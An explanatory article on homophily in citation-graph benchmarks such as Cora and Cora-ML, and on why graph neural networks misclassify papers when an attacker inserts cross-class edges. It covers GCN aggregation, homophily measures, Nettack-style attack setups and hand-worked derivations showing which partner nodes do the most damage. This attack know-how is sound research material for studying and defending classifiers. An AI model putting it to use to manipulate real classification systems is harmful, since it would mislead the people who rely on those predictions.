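# Homophily in citation graphs and the vulnerability of graph neural networks to inserted cross-class edges

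## Citation graphs, graph neural networks and edge attacks

A citation graph is a network of scientific papers in which a link joins two papers if one cites the other. Most citations are between papers on the same topic, an example of *homophily*, the tendency of similar items to link to each other. Graph neural networks (GNNs), machine-learning models that make predictions about items in a network, benefit from homophily when they classify papers by topic. They combine each paper's text with the text of the papers it links to, and on citation graphs they are far more accurate than models that use the text alone. But an attacker can easily change the topic a GNN predicts for a paper by adding a few well-chosen false citations to it. The usual explanation is that combining text helps when linked papers share a topic, but a link to a paper on another topic adds misleading information.

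### Papers as data

Cora, a standard benchmark, holds 2,708 machine-learning papers. Each has one of seven topics, which *A Comprehensive Analytical Survey on Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2021) lists as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. Much of the research on attacks uses a related dataset, Cora-ML. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) uses its largest connected part, which has 2,810 papers and 7,981 citations, or between five and six links per paper on average. *EvA* (2025), a more recent attack paper, also uses Cora-ML, along with Citeseer (computer science) and PubMed (diabetes research).

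In a citation graph, papers are nodes and citations are edges. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016) gives the usual construction. If paper *i* cites paper *j*, the entries for (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *i*) in a square table, the adjacency matrix, both become 1. The matrix therefore does not show which paper cited the other. This matters for attacks because anyone can give a paper a new neighbour by citing it, without any action by its authors.

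Each node also has a "bag-of-words" feature vector, with one entry for every word in a fixed vocabulary. In the simplest form, an entry is 1 if the word occurs in the paper's text and 0 if it does not. The version of Cora used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) has a vocabulary of 1,433 words. A short text contains only a small fraction of them, so nearly all the entries are zero, and two papers on the same topic may have few words in common.

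The topics serve as labels, and the model gets only some of them. *Node classification* is the task of predicting the class of every node from the whole graph, all the features and the known labels. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, which is 140 papers in Cora, or about 5% of the total. Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes and used half of those for training and half to decide when to stop, so accuracy figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. In both cases, the graph used in training includes the unlabelled papers with their words and links, but without their topics.

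### Homophily, from people to documents

The term "homophily" comes from sociology. Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton formulated the concept in 1954 to describe people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. More than a hundred studies have since found it in social networks, based on traits such as age, education and occupation.

Computer scientists found the same pattern, and its limits, when they began to classify documents that link to one another. *Enhanced hypertext categorization using hyperlinks* (Chakrabarti, Dom and Indyk, 1998) sorted US patents into twelve categories. A classifier that used only each patent's own words got 36% of them wrong. Adding the words of the patents it cited and of those that cited it raised the error to 38%. One reason was that patents often cite across categories. Those on voltage regulators, for example, frequently cite those on electrical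 transmission. The researchers had picked categories with many links between them to make the problem hard. Using the neighbours' topics instead of their words, with a statistical model of which topics tend to link to which, reduced the error to 21%. A GNN also mixes in the neighbours' words, and whether this helps appears to depend on where the links go.

The standard measure is the homophily ratio, *h*. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, define it as the share of a graph's edges that join nodes of the same class. If edges fell at random among seven classes of equal size, *h* would be about 1/7, or 0.14. A graph is homophilous if its *h* is well above that level and *heterophilous* if it is well below, meaning that its edges mostly join nodes of different classes, as in a food web, where predators link to prey. An edge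 between two nodes of different classes is a *cross-class edge* in either kind of graph.

Researchers also use "homophily" to mean that linked nodes have similar features, whatever their labels. In citation graphs the two kinds of homophily usually occur together, because papers on the same topic share vocabulary. But two papers with different topic labels may use nearly the same words, and a defence that compares only words will then miss an edge inserted between them.

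### What a graph convolutional network computes

A GNN works in layers, and each layer does two things to every node. It first combines the node's current numbers with those of its neighbours, a step called *aggregation*, and then transforms the result with weights that it has learned from the labelled examples. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), the model at the centre of most of the studies that follow, uses this rule:

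H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W )

- H is a table with one row of numbers per node. In the first layer it is simply the word vectors. H′ is the new table that the layer produces.
- A is the adjacency matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding I links every node to itself, so that a paper's own words stay in the sum.
- D is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each node, its degree (its number of edges) plus one for the link to itself.
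- W is the table of learned weights, the same for every node.
- σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The two factors of D^(−1/2) give a neighbour *u* a weight of 1/√((d_v + 1)(d_u + 1)) in the sum for node *v*, where d is the degree. If a paper has three neighbours, its own words get a weight of 1/4. A neighbour that also has three links gets 1/4, and one with 99 links gets 1/20. The weights depend only on the degrees, so a neighbour on an unrelated topic counts as much as one on the same topic with the same number of links.

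Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, and the second ends in a softmax function, which turns each paper's row into a probability for each topic. Training adjusts the two weight tables until the labelled papers get high probabilities for their correct topics. After the first layer, a paper's row contains information from its neighbours. The second layer combines the neighbours' rows, which adds information from their neighbours, so the sum includes words only from papers within two links. More layers would reach further, but when Kipf and Welling varied the depth on the citation datasets, two or three layers gave the best results.

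### Why it helps to average like with like

Sparse word lists are noisy evidence. An abstract on reinforcement learning may happen not to contain the word "reward", but the abstracts of the papers it links to probably do. Suppose each paper's vector consists of a profile typical of its topic plus some random deviation. The plain average of four vectors on the same topic keeps the profile intact and, if the deviations are independent, cuts their variance to a quarter. Real papers are not quite independent, since a paper and its references often share a narrow subject as well as a broad topic, so the actual gain will be smaller than this. It is still large. Kipf and Welling compared their GCN with the same network minus the graph:

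| Dataset | Without the graph | With the graph (GCN) |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 46.5% | 70.3% |
| Cora | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| PubMed | 71.4% | 79.0% |

They also tried a version that leaves each paper out of its own sum, so that a layer combines only the neighbours. Accuracy on Cora fell by one percentage point, to 80.5%. With two layers, a paper's own words still return through its neighbours, so this version does not remove them entirely. Even so, the result gives some idea of how much the model's accuracy depends on the neighbours.

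Earlier methods added a penalty whenever two linked nodes received different predictions, which assumes homophily, meaning that linked nodes share a label. Kipf and Welling objected that an edge need not mean similarity, and they dropped the penalty so that their graph convolutional network (GCN) could learn from the graph more freely. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, then showed that the convolution is itself a form of smoothing, which replaces each node's features with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours. In their account, the GCN works because nodes in the same cluster have many links to each other, so smoothing makes their features similar and the classes easier to separate. This means that the GCN still relies on homophily, even without the penalty.

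Their measurements on Cora, with 20 labels per topic, fit this. One round of smoothing raised the accuracy of a one-layer network from 53% to 71%, and two rounds raised the accuracy of a two-layer network from 56% to 80%.

Smoothing can also make classes harder to tell apart. Li and colleagues ran untrained GCNs of increasing depth on the social network of a karate club with 34 members in two classes. Two layers separated the classes fairly well, but with three or more the classes ran together. They proved that if smoothing continues indefinitely, all the nodes in a connected part of the graph end up with the same features, apart from a factor that depends on degree. Smoothing makes classes more distinct when most of the mixing happens within them, but it blurs them when enough features pass between classes.

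The comparisons show that the graph helps a lot, but they do not yet isolate homophily as the cause, because all three datasets in the table are citation graphs in which most links connect papers of the same class. Separating the effect of homophily from the effect of having more text per paper requires an experiment that varies homophily.

### What the attacker can do

It was not obvious in advance that GNNs would be fragile. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that using the graph could make predictions harder to shift, because each draws on many papers instead of one, or could let a change to one paper spread and disrupt the predictions for others. Later work has largely kept their paper's way of describing attacks.

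The *target node* is the paper whose prediction the attacker wants to change. The attacker inserts or deletes edges, and the node at the other end of such an edge is the *partner node* (Zhu and colleagues call it the "gambit" node). The attacker can also alter the words in a paper, but the homophily explanation concerns edges. A *budget* limits the number of changes. Zügner and colleagues set it at the target's degree plus two in their main experiments, so a paper with four links allows six changes. They tied the budget to degree because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. They also required the altered graph to keep a similar degree distribution, to make the changes harder to notice.

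In a *direct* attack, the attacker changes the target's own edges. An *indirect* attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an "influencer attack", works through other nodes, for example by adding edges to the target's neighbours. This is possible because a two-layer GCN uses information from nodes two hops away. An attacker may also have no single target and try to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

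Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. *Evasion* changes it after training, when the model's weights are fixed. *Poisoning* changes it before training, so the model learns its weights from the corrupted graph. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate what the model will learn, but it is more realistic for citation graphs, where the papers to classify are already present during training. Evasion makes it easier to study why an attack works, because with fixed weights any change in the prediction must come from what the new edges bring into the sum. After poisoning, the weights may have changed as well, and it takes more work to separate the two effects.

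Attackers usually do not know the weights of the model they face, so they train a stand-in, called a *surrogate model*. They choose the changes that hurt the surrogate's predictions most and hope that the same changes hurt the real model's. Zügner and colleagues use a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function σ as their surrogate. Removing σ collapses the two weight tables into one, which makes it fast to compute exactly how each possible edge would change the target's scores. The attack makes the most damaging change, recomputes, and repeats until it has used up its budget of changes.

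The usual measure of an attack's success is the *classification margin*, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If a GCN gives a paper on theory a probability of 0.7 for theory and 0.2 for neural networks, the next most likely topic, the margin is 0.5. If the attack changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the margin falls to −0.3. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the paper. The margin also shows when an attack has brought a paper closer to being misclassified, which a count of errors misses.

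### The explanation and the evidence it needs

According to Zhu and colleagues, many GNNs exploit the correlation between linked nodes, so they can be sensitive to changes that make a graph more heterophilous. This explanation involves three claims.

1. The graph is homophilous: most edges join papers on the same topic.
2. The model relies on this. Its aggregation produces useful features because a paper's neighbours mostly share its class.
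3. A cross-class edge feeds the model misleading input. It adds words typical of another topic to the target's sum and pushes the margin down.

Early work on these attacks assumed, but did not show, that linking papers of different classes hinders classification. Zügner and colleagues compared their attack with a simple baseline that links the target to random papers of other classes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) describes poisoning attacks after which a GNN can do worse than a model that ignores the graph. The paper found only small statistical differences between the attack's edges and ordinary ones, and did not explain why the attack's changes were so destructive.

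Anyone who knows the papers' true topics can compute a citation graph's homophily, *h*, by counting. However, a single value for the whole graph may hide papers whose neighbours are mostly on other topics.

Reliance on homophily is harder to establish. Mathematical analysis can show how the GCN rule responds to neighbours of each class, but it requires a simplified model and an idealised graph. Experiments on generated graphs can vary *h* while holding the other properties steady, which is impossible with real citation graphs. Graphs that are already heterophilous offer a further check.

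Attack experiments measure how far accuracy falls when edges are inserted, but do not by themselves show why. Statistics of the inserted edges show which edges were added in the attacks, but an edge between two classes often differs from ordinary edges in other ways too, such as how few words the two papers share or how few links the partner node has. The inference from effective attacks to lower homophily also cannot be reversed, since, as Zhu and colleagues note, a change can lower homophily without being an effective attack. Defence experiments come closer to a causal test because they remove suspicious edges, or reduce their weight in the aggregation, and measure how much accuracy returns. The recovery may last only until an attacker designs around the defence, so researchers also run *adaptive* attacks, built with knowledge of the defence, and compute *certificates*, proofs that no change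 within a stated budget can alter a given prediction.

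## Measurements of homophily in Cora-ML and other citation benchmarks

In Cora-ML, about 78% of links join two papers on the same topic. The figures for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are between 74% and 81%. In Cora, links placed at random would join same-topic papers only about 17% of the time, so the first claim of the usual explanation, that these graphs are homophilous, holds. The exact percentages depend on which copy of a dataset the researchers used and on how many classes it has.

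### Counting same-topic links

The homophily ratio, h, is the fraction of links that join papers on the same topic. For example, in a graph of six papers, A, B and C are on theory, and D, E and F are on neural networks. The links are A–B, A–C, B–C, D–E, D–F and C–D. Only C–D joins two topics, so h = 5/6, or 0.83.

*Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) interprets h as the probability of correctly guessing the topic at one end of a random edge by copying the topic at the other end. In a graph with h = 0.8, copying a neighbour's topic therefore classifies papers fairly well without using their text.

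A second measure, *node homophily*, is the share of a paper's neighbours that are on the same topic, averaged over all papers. In the example, A, B, E and F have only same-topic neighbours and score 1. C and D each have two same-topic neighbours out of three and score 2/3. The average is 0.89, a little higher than h, because h gives more weight to papers with many links, and the papers with the most links, C and D, are the ones linked across topics.

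### Correcting for chance

If classes are equal in size, placing edges at random gives an h of about 0.17 with six classes and 0.33 with three. The same h is therefore further above chance in CiteSeer, which has six classes, than in PubMed, which has three.

Unequal class sizes cause a bigger problem, because when one class dominates, most random edges join two of its members. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares two graphs of 100 nodes and two classes, with edges placed at random. With classes of 50 and 50, the expected h is 0.5. With classes of 98 and 2, it is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, so the second graph appears almost perfectly homophilous even though its edges are random.

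The usual correction subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the result so that a perfectly homophilous graph still scores 1:

h_adj = (h − Σ p_k²) / (1 − Σ p_k²)

Here p_k is the share of all edge ends that belong to class k. Platonov and colleagues call this measure *adjusted homophily*, and network scientists call it the assortativity coefficient. It is close to 0 when edges are placed at random, whatever the class sizes. In the six-paper example, 7 of the 12 edge ends belong to theory papers and 5 to neural-network papers. Random placement would give (7/12)² + (5/12)² = 0.514, so the adjusted value is (0.833 − 0.514)/(1 − 0.514), or about 0.66.

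*Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists the size of each topic in Cora, from 180 to 818 papers, and its average degree. The same calculation with these figures gives a chance level of about 0.17, slightly above the 0.14 for seven equal classes. Correcting for chance lowers Cora's h from 0.81 to 0.77, which agrees with the value that Platonov and colleagues report. The correction matters much more for "questions", a two-class dataset with an h of 0.84 but an adjusted homophily of only 0.02.

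Adjusted homophily also has flaws. Its minimum value varies from graph to graph, and adding a cross-class edge to a graph with low homophily can raise the measure. Platonov and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when adjusted homophily is above 0.5. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are all above 0.5, so inserting a cross-class edge lowers their adjusted homophily.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed a replacement, *unbiased homophily*, which avoids these problems except in rare cases. For each pair of classes, it compares the number of edges between them with the number expected from the edges within each class. Its value on the six-paper graph is also 0.66. The choice between the two corrections probably matters little for graphs as homophilous as the citation benchmarks.

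All these measures ignore which other topics a paper links to. If theory papers always cited neural-network papers and never each other, a neighbour's topic would still help predict a paper's own topic, even though h was low. Platonov and colleagues measure this as *label informativeness*, the share of the uncertainty about a paper's topic that disappears once a neighbour's topic is known. It is 0.59 in Cora, 0.45 in CiteSeer and 0.41 in PubMed.

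### Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs

Cora and Cora-ML are often confused. Both datasets come from a collection of computer-science papers that Andrew McCallum and colleagues described in 2000. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) traces Cora's later history. In 2003, Qing Lu and Lise Getoor extracted 2,708 of the papers and gave each a topic label and a word vector. A 2016 release reordered the papers into the version that most GNN researchers now use.

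Papers report three different edge counts even for this one dataset. *A Bayesian Framework for Community Detection Integrating Content and Link* (2012) counts 5,429 citations. *Semi-Supervised Collective Classification via Hybrid Label Regularization* (2012) ignores direction and counts 5,278 links. This count is presumably lower because two papers that cite each other share a single link. Other papers list 10,556 edges, which is 5,278 counted once in each direction.

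Cora-ML is a separate extraction from the same source as Cora. *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (2022) credits it to a 2018 paper by Aleksandar Bojchevski and Stephan Günnemann. Cora-ML has 2,995 papers, of which 2,810 are in its largest connected part, the version that Zügner and colleagues attacked. Its vocabulary has 2,879 words, about twice as many as Cora's 1,433. The largest connected part has about 50% more edges than Cora (7,981) but only 4% more papers.

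*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) mixes up Cora and Cora-ML. Its dataset table lists 2,708 papers, 1,433 words and 5,429 edges under the name "CORA-ML" and cites Bojchevski and Günnemann. The name and citation belong to Cora-ML, but the numbers are Cora's. The experiments may have used either graph, so comparing their accuracy figures directly with those of Zügner and colleagues is risky.

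### The benchmark values

*Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (2024) reports a homophily of 78.44% for the 2,810-paper version of Cora-ML. The table also lists values from Platonov and colleagues, who used each whole graph, and from Zhu and colleagues, who used smaller versions of Cora and CiteSeer.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | h | Adjusted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
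| Cora-ML, largest connected part | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 0.784 | – | *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 | Platonov and colleagues |
| Cora, smaller version | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 0.804 | – | Zhu and colleagues |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.67 | Platonov and colleagues |
| CiteSeer, smaller version | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 0.736 | – | Zhu and colleagues |
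| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.802 | – | Zhu and colleagues |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | Platonov and colleagues |

The Cora-ML source gives no adjusted value, but adjusted homophily can be at most 0.75 because the chance level with seven classes is at least 1/7. *Graph Neural Diffusion via Generalized Opinion Dynamics* (2025) supports the raw figure with a second measurement, 0.79 for the 2,995-paper version.

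PubMed and Cora have almost the same edge homophily (h), but PubMed has only three classes, so about a third of random links would join papers in the same class, and its adjusted value is therefore lower. CiteSeer has the lowest value on both measures, though about three quarters of its links join papers in the same class.

The version of a dataset can affect measured homophily more than the choice of measure does. *GATTA* (2026) uses a version of CiteSeer with 1,681 papers and an h of 92.76%. Only 7% of the links in that version cross topics, compared with about 26% in the versions in the table. An attack result for "CiteSeer" is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of nodes.

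Cora-ML is highly homophilous, even though more than a fifth of its links connect papers on different topics. *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* reports that, averaged over the classes, the link rate is 1.69% for pairs of papers on the same topic and 0.06% for pairs on different topics, which is about 28 times lower. But far more pairs are on different topics, so the lower rate still results in about 1,700 cross-class links.

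### Shared words across links

Wu and colleagues compared the words of linked papers using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. In their citation graph, they examined papers that a trained GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. Before any attack, few edges joined papers with no words in common.

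The similarity between linked papers can still be quite low. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe two neighbours with a Jaccard score of 0.113 as similar. If each paper had 20 words from the vocabulary, the two would share about four. This fits the account that aggregation reduces noise.

The values in the table do not directly measure how similar the linked texts are. Platonov and colleagues restrict their measures to labels, partly because features differ widely in type and scale between datasets.

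### Differences between papers

The average also hides differences between individual papers. *AGS-GNN* (2024) computes *local* homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have the same class as the node, for every node in one homophilous graph and one heterophilous graph. Both graphs contain some nodes with mostly same-class neighbours and others with mostly other-class neighbours.

Local homophily in Cora inevitably varies between papers because most papers have few links. A paper with one link has a local homophily of either 0 or 1, and a paper with four or fewer links cannot have a value between 0.75 and 1. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports an average of 0.8252 over all papers, so many papers must be above this average and others well below it.

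If more than 35% of Cora's papers had at least half their links to other topics, the average could not be as high as 0.8252. So at least 65% have mostly same-topic neighbours, and the true share may be much higher.

Suresh and colleagues, cited by Platonov and colleagues, found that homophily varies across a graph and that GNNs predict better where local homophily is higher. This correlation is expected if GNNs depend on same-class neighbours, but papers that cite across topics may also be harder to classify from their text.

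The number of links per paper is low in all four datasets. Dividing twice the number of edges by the number of nodes gives these averages:

- CiteSeer: 2.7
- Cora: 3.9
- PubMed: 4.5
- Cora-ML: 5.7

The typical paper probably has fewer links than this, because a few heavily cited papers raise the average. The average also varies slightly between topics, ranging in Cora from 3.46 links in the largest topic to 4.74 in the second smallest.

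Low degree makes a paper's neighbourhood easy to change. Suppose a Cora-ML paper has one link, to a paper on its own topic, and an attacker adds a link to a paper on another topic. The paper's local homophily drops from 1 to 0.5, but the h of the whole graph falls by only about 0.0001. An attack on a single paper therefore barely changes the graph's overall homophily, even when it greatly changes the neighbourhood that the model uses for that paper.

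### What the labels and datasets leave out

The roughly 1,700 cross-class links in Cora-ML are ordinary citations. Many probably reflect real connections between topics, so a cross-class edge is not necessarily misleading. Some labels also overlap. *A Comprehensive Analytical Survey on Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning Methods* lists "Agents", "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning" among CiteSeer's six classes. A machine-learning paper's citation of an artificial-intelligence paper therefore counts as heterophilous in CiteSeer, although few readers would find it surprising.

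Homophily also depends on how finely the labels divide the field. *Graph Neural Diffusion via Generalized Opinion Dynamics* reports an h of 0.57 for Cora-Full, a larger dataset related to Cora-ML, with 19,793 papers and 70 classes. It reports 0.83 for DBLP, a citation graph of similar size with only four classes. Differences between the papers in the two datasets may explain part of the gap, but finer labels turn many same-class citations into cross-class ones.

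The ogbn-arxiv dataset, which has 169,343 papers, shows the effect of labels more clearly. With 40 subject areas as labels, Platonov and colleagues measure an h of 0.65 and an adjusted value of 0.59. The same papers and links have an h of 0.22 and an adjusted value of 0.01 when the labels are publication years instead. Homophily therefore depends on both the links and the labels, and a citation graph can lack it for some classification tasks.

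Most studies also discard the direction of citations, which seems to have little effect on measured homophily in these graphs. *Edge Directionality Improves Learning on Heterophilic Graphs* (2023) includes Cora-ML and ogbn-arxiv as directed graphs and finds that using direction barely changes the effective homophily of homophilous datasets.

The data also contains errors. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* found 32 duplicated papers among Cora's 2,708. That is probably too few to change the overall results, but duplicates could make classification slightly easier if one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set.

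A larger concern is that results from these benchmarks may not generalise well. Three of the four contain computer-science papers, two of those come from the same original collection, and the fourth covers only diabetes research. *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) warns that Cora may be too small and simple to represent larger graphs. Ogbn-arxiv, for example, is less homophilous than Cora and averages almost 14 links per paper, more than three times as many. One or two inserted edges therefore make up a much smaller share of an average paper's neighbourhood, so a budget that is large for a Cora paper may be small for one in ogbn-arxiv.

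## Mathematical analysis of one inserted cross-class edge

The size of the change that one inserted edge causes in a prediction depends partly on the attacked paper and partly on the paper it is linked to. A model small enough to work through by hand explains much of the pattern.

### A paper's score as an average

In this analysis, each paper in the graph belongs to one of two topics and has a single feature, which is +1 for the first topic and −1 for the second. The model has one layer and no weights to learn. It takes the plain mean of the feature over a paper and its neighbours, and predicts the first topic if the mean is positive and the second if it is negative.

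Suppose the target is on the first topic and has d neighbours, of which a share h are on the same topic (its local homophily). The target's own feature adds 1 to the sum, the neighbours on its topic add dh, and the others subtract d(1 − h). An attacker now inserts k links to papers on the other topic. Each one subtracts 1 from the sum and adds one more paper to the mean, so the score becomes

score = (1 + d(2h − 1) − k) / (d + 1 + k)

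The denominator is always positive, so the model misclassifies the target once k exceeds 1 + d(2h − 1). This threshold is the target's *lead*: among the papers in the average, including the target itself, the number on the target's topic minus the number on the other topic. Each inserted cross-class edge reduces the lead by one.

With Cora-ML's averages (5.7 links per paper, 78% of them within the topic), the lead is about 4.2, so the attacker needs five insertions. The lead is at most d + 1, when all the neighbours share the target's topic, so d + 2 insertions are always enough in this model. Zügner and colleagues allowed the same budget in their main experiments.

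### Why insertion does more than deletion

An attacker could also delete one of the target's links to a paper on the same topic. The table compares one insertion with one deletion for a small and a large neighbourhood, each with 80% of its links to papers on the target's topic.

| Neighbours on the same topic | Neighbours on the other topic | Score before | After one cross-class insertion | After one same-class deletion |
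|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.608 | 0.577 | 0.600 |

In the small neighbourhood, both changes cut the lead from 4 to 3, but the model divides that lead by seven papers after the insertion and by only five after the deletion. If the current score is s, an insertion lowers it by (1 + s)/(d + 2) and a deletion by (1 − s)/d. The insertion lowers the score more in a homophilous neighbourhood because the added −1 is far from the mean, while the deleted +1 was close to it. When all the neighbours are on the target's topic, the score is 1, and deleting one of them does not change it.

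This advantage is in how far the score moves. An insertion and a deletion count equally towards changing the predicted topic in this model, because each reduces the lead by one. However, deleting all four same-topic links in the small neighbourhood only brings the score to 0, a tie, whereas a fifth insertion changes the prediction. Deletion alone cannot cause a misclassification unless the target already has at least two neighbours on the other topic.

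The attacker also has far more insertions than deletions to choose from. A Cora-ML paper with five links has five possible deletions and 2,804 possible insertions. In the plain-mean model, all cross-class partners do the same damage, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them, but in a real GCN the damage varies a lot between partners.

### Why papers with few links are easier to attack

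One insertion lowers the small neighbourhood's average by 0.238 and the large one's by 0.031, nearly eight times less, because the new paper is one of seven in the small neighbourhood and one of 52 in the large one.

The number of insertions needed to change the prediction also rises with degree, from five to 32 in these two examples. With a fixed budget of five, the attacker changes the prediction for the paper with five links but only lowers the other paper's score to 0.464. A budget that grows with degree removes most of the protection that high degree provides. Under Zügner and colleagues' rule, the attacker gets seven changes against the first paper and 52 against the second, more than enough to change both predictions.

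Degree alone does not determine how many insertions an attacker needs, because two papers with the same number of links can have very different leads. The attacker needs six insertions for a paper whose four neighbours are all on its own topic, but only two if two of those neighbours are on the other topic.

### Low-degree partners with extreme scores

Zügner and colleagues found that a few changes are enough to reduce accuracy sharply. The plain mean overstates the difficulty of doing this because it gives every neighbor the same weight and feature strength.

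A GCN gives a neighbour's features a weight of 1/√((d_v + 1)(d_u + 1)), where d_v and d_u are the numbers of links the two papers have. The inserted edge raises both numbers by one. A target that had five links now has six, so its own features get a weight of 1/7, or 0.143. If the partner had one link before the attack, its features get a weight of 1/√(7 × 3), or 0.218, which is more than the target's own. If the partner had 50 links, the weight is only 0.052.

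The next table applies these weights to the small neighbourhood, assuming each existing neighbour has five links. It still uses one layer and features of +1 and −1.

| Links the partner had before | Weight of the first partner inserted | Insertions needed to change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.218 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.052 | 11 |

An attacker who chooses partners with one link therefore needs three insertions, two fewer than with the plain mean. Looking at the partner's text can reduce the number further. A trained model multiplies a paper's word vector by learned weights, so a paper full of words typical of one topic gets an extreme score rather than just +1 or −1. If a partner with one link has a score of −3, one insertion is enough, because it lowers the target's score from 0.667 to −0.049.

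An attacker who can calculate these effects will find such partners. Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, calculates them on a linear surrogate model. They proved a formula for the new two-layer weight between any pair of nodes after one edge changes. The formula uses only the old weight, a few node degrees and the links among the nodes involved, so the attack does not have to recompute the whole table of weights for each candidate edge.

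Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, wrote out Nettack's objective in terms of degrees and inferred that the attack tends to give the target new low-degree neighbours and to increase the number of neighbours the target shares with other nodes. The inference about degree is plausible, but low degree alone gives less of an advantage in a two-layer GCN than in a one-layer GCN, because the new neighbour's own neighbours also influence the target, and a well-connected neighbour brings many of them.

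Suppose one partner has a single link, to a paper on its own topic, and another has 50, of which 40 go to papers on its own topic and 10 to papers on the target's. Each of these neighbours has five links. If both partners have a score of −1, the contributions that arrive through the new link lower the target's two-layer score by 0.108 and 0.095 respectively. If both have a score of −3, the losses are 0.316 and 0.112. These figures leave out the reweighting of the target's old neighbours, which is the same for both partners. The losses differ more at −3 because the GCN averages a partner's score with those of its neighbours, which dilutes an extreme score much more when there are 50 of them than when there are one or two. Low degree therefore helps the attacker most when the partner's score is also extreme.

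*Structack* (2021) tested the effect of node degree without searching for extreme scores. The experiment added links equal to 5% of a graph's edges, then trained an ordinary nonlinear GCN on the modified graph. Links between pairs of high-degree nodes did less damage than links between pairs of low-degree nodes, as the paper's analysis of a linear model had predicted.

### Theorem 1: harmful changes reduce homophily

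The examples so far use two classes and one attacked paper. Zhu and colleagues (the 2022 paper on heterophily and robustness) proved a more general result for any number of classes, C. They measured damage by the *attack loss*, which is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so a harmful change raises the loss. Theorem 1 has the following assumptions:

- The graph has no links from a node to itself. The model adds them.
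- A node's feature vector has one entry per class. Every entry is (1 − p)/C, and the entry for the node's own class has an extra p, which sets the strength of the signal.
- A share h of each node's neighbours belong to its own class. The rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The model is a linear GNN with two layers, each of which takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbours. One table of weights then turns the result into class scores.
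- The training set includes at least one node from each class. The training nodes, the target and all their direct neighbours have the same degree, d.
- The attacker makes one change after training, so the weights stay fixed. The change involves the target and a partner of degree d_a that the model classifies correctly.
- The homophily h is at least 1/C, the level expected by chance with equal classes.

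Under these assumptions, the attack loss increases only if the change makes the graph more heterophilous, so the attacker must add a cross-class edge or path to the target or remove a same-class one. The second part of the theorem is that a change to the target's own edges raises the loss more than a change further away.

The proof follows the difference between a node's entry for its own class and its entry for any other class. This difference starts at p. One round of averaging multiplies it by

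λ = (C − 1 + d(hC − 1)) / ((C − 1)(d + 1))

With two classes, λ equals (1 + d(2h − 1))/(d + 1), which is the score of an unattacked paper in the plain-mean model. After two rounds, the difference is pλ². Training can find weights that undo this shrinkage exactly, giving every training node a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so the margin before the attack is 1.

A new edge then affects the target in two ways. The partner's features enter the target's first average, and the partner's own first average enters the target's second one. If the partner belongs to another class, the target's margin falls by

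(1/(d_a + 1)) × (λ_a + 1/(d + 1)) / λ²

where λ_a is λ with the partner's degree in place of d. The signal strength p has cancelled out. When h is at least 1/C, the term hC − 1 is not negative, so λ_a is positive and so is the whole expression. A cross-class edge therefore reduces the margin. A same-class edge raises it by the same amount, and deleting either kind of edge has the opposite effect from adding it. For a change further away, the partner's features do not enter the target's first average, so the term 1/(d + 1) drops out and the damage is smaller.

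Zhu and colleagues simplified the proof by assuming that the new edge does not change the weights of the existing ones. In their formula, inserting a cross-class edge therefore does as much damage as deleting a same-class edge if the partners have equal degrees. The asymmetry in the plain-mean model comes from the change in the denominator, which this assumption removes. Theorem 1 thus supports the claim about cross-class edges but does not explain why insertion does more damage than deletion.

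The formula also exaggerates the effect of the partner's degree, d_a. It gives the new edge a weight of 1/(d_a + 1), whereas a plain mean at the target, which has degree d, would give it 1/(d + 1). Both weights are positive, so the effect has the same direction with either, but its size differs. With seven classes, h = 0.8 and a target of degree 5, the published formula gives a fall of 0.81 for a partner with one link and 0.03 for a partner with 50. With the plain-mean weight, the falls are 0.27 and 0.24. A GCN's weight lies between the two, so the theorem is more reliable for identifying harmful edges than for estimating the size of the harm.

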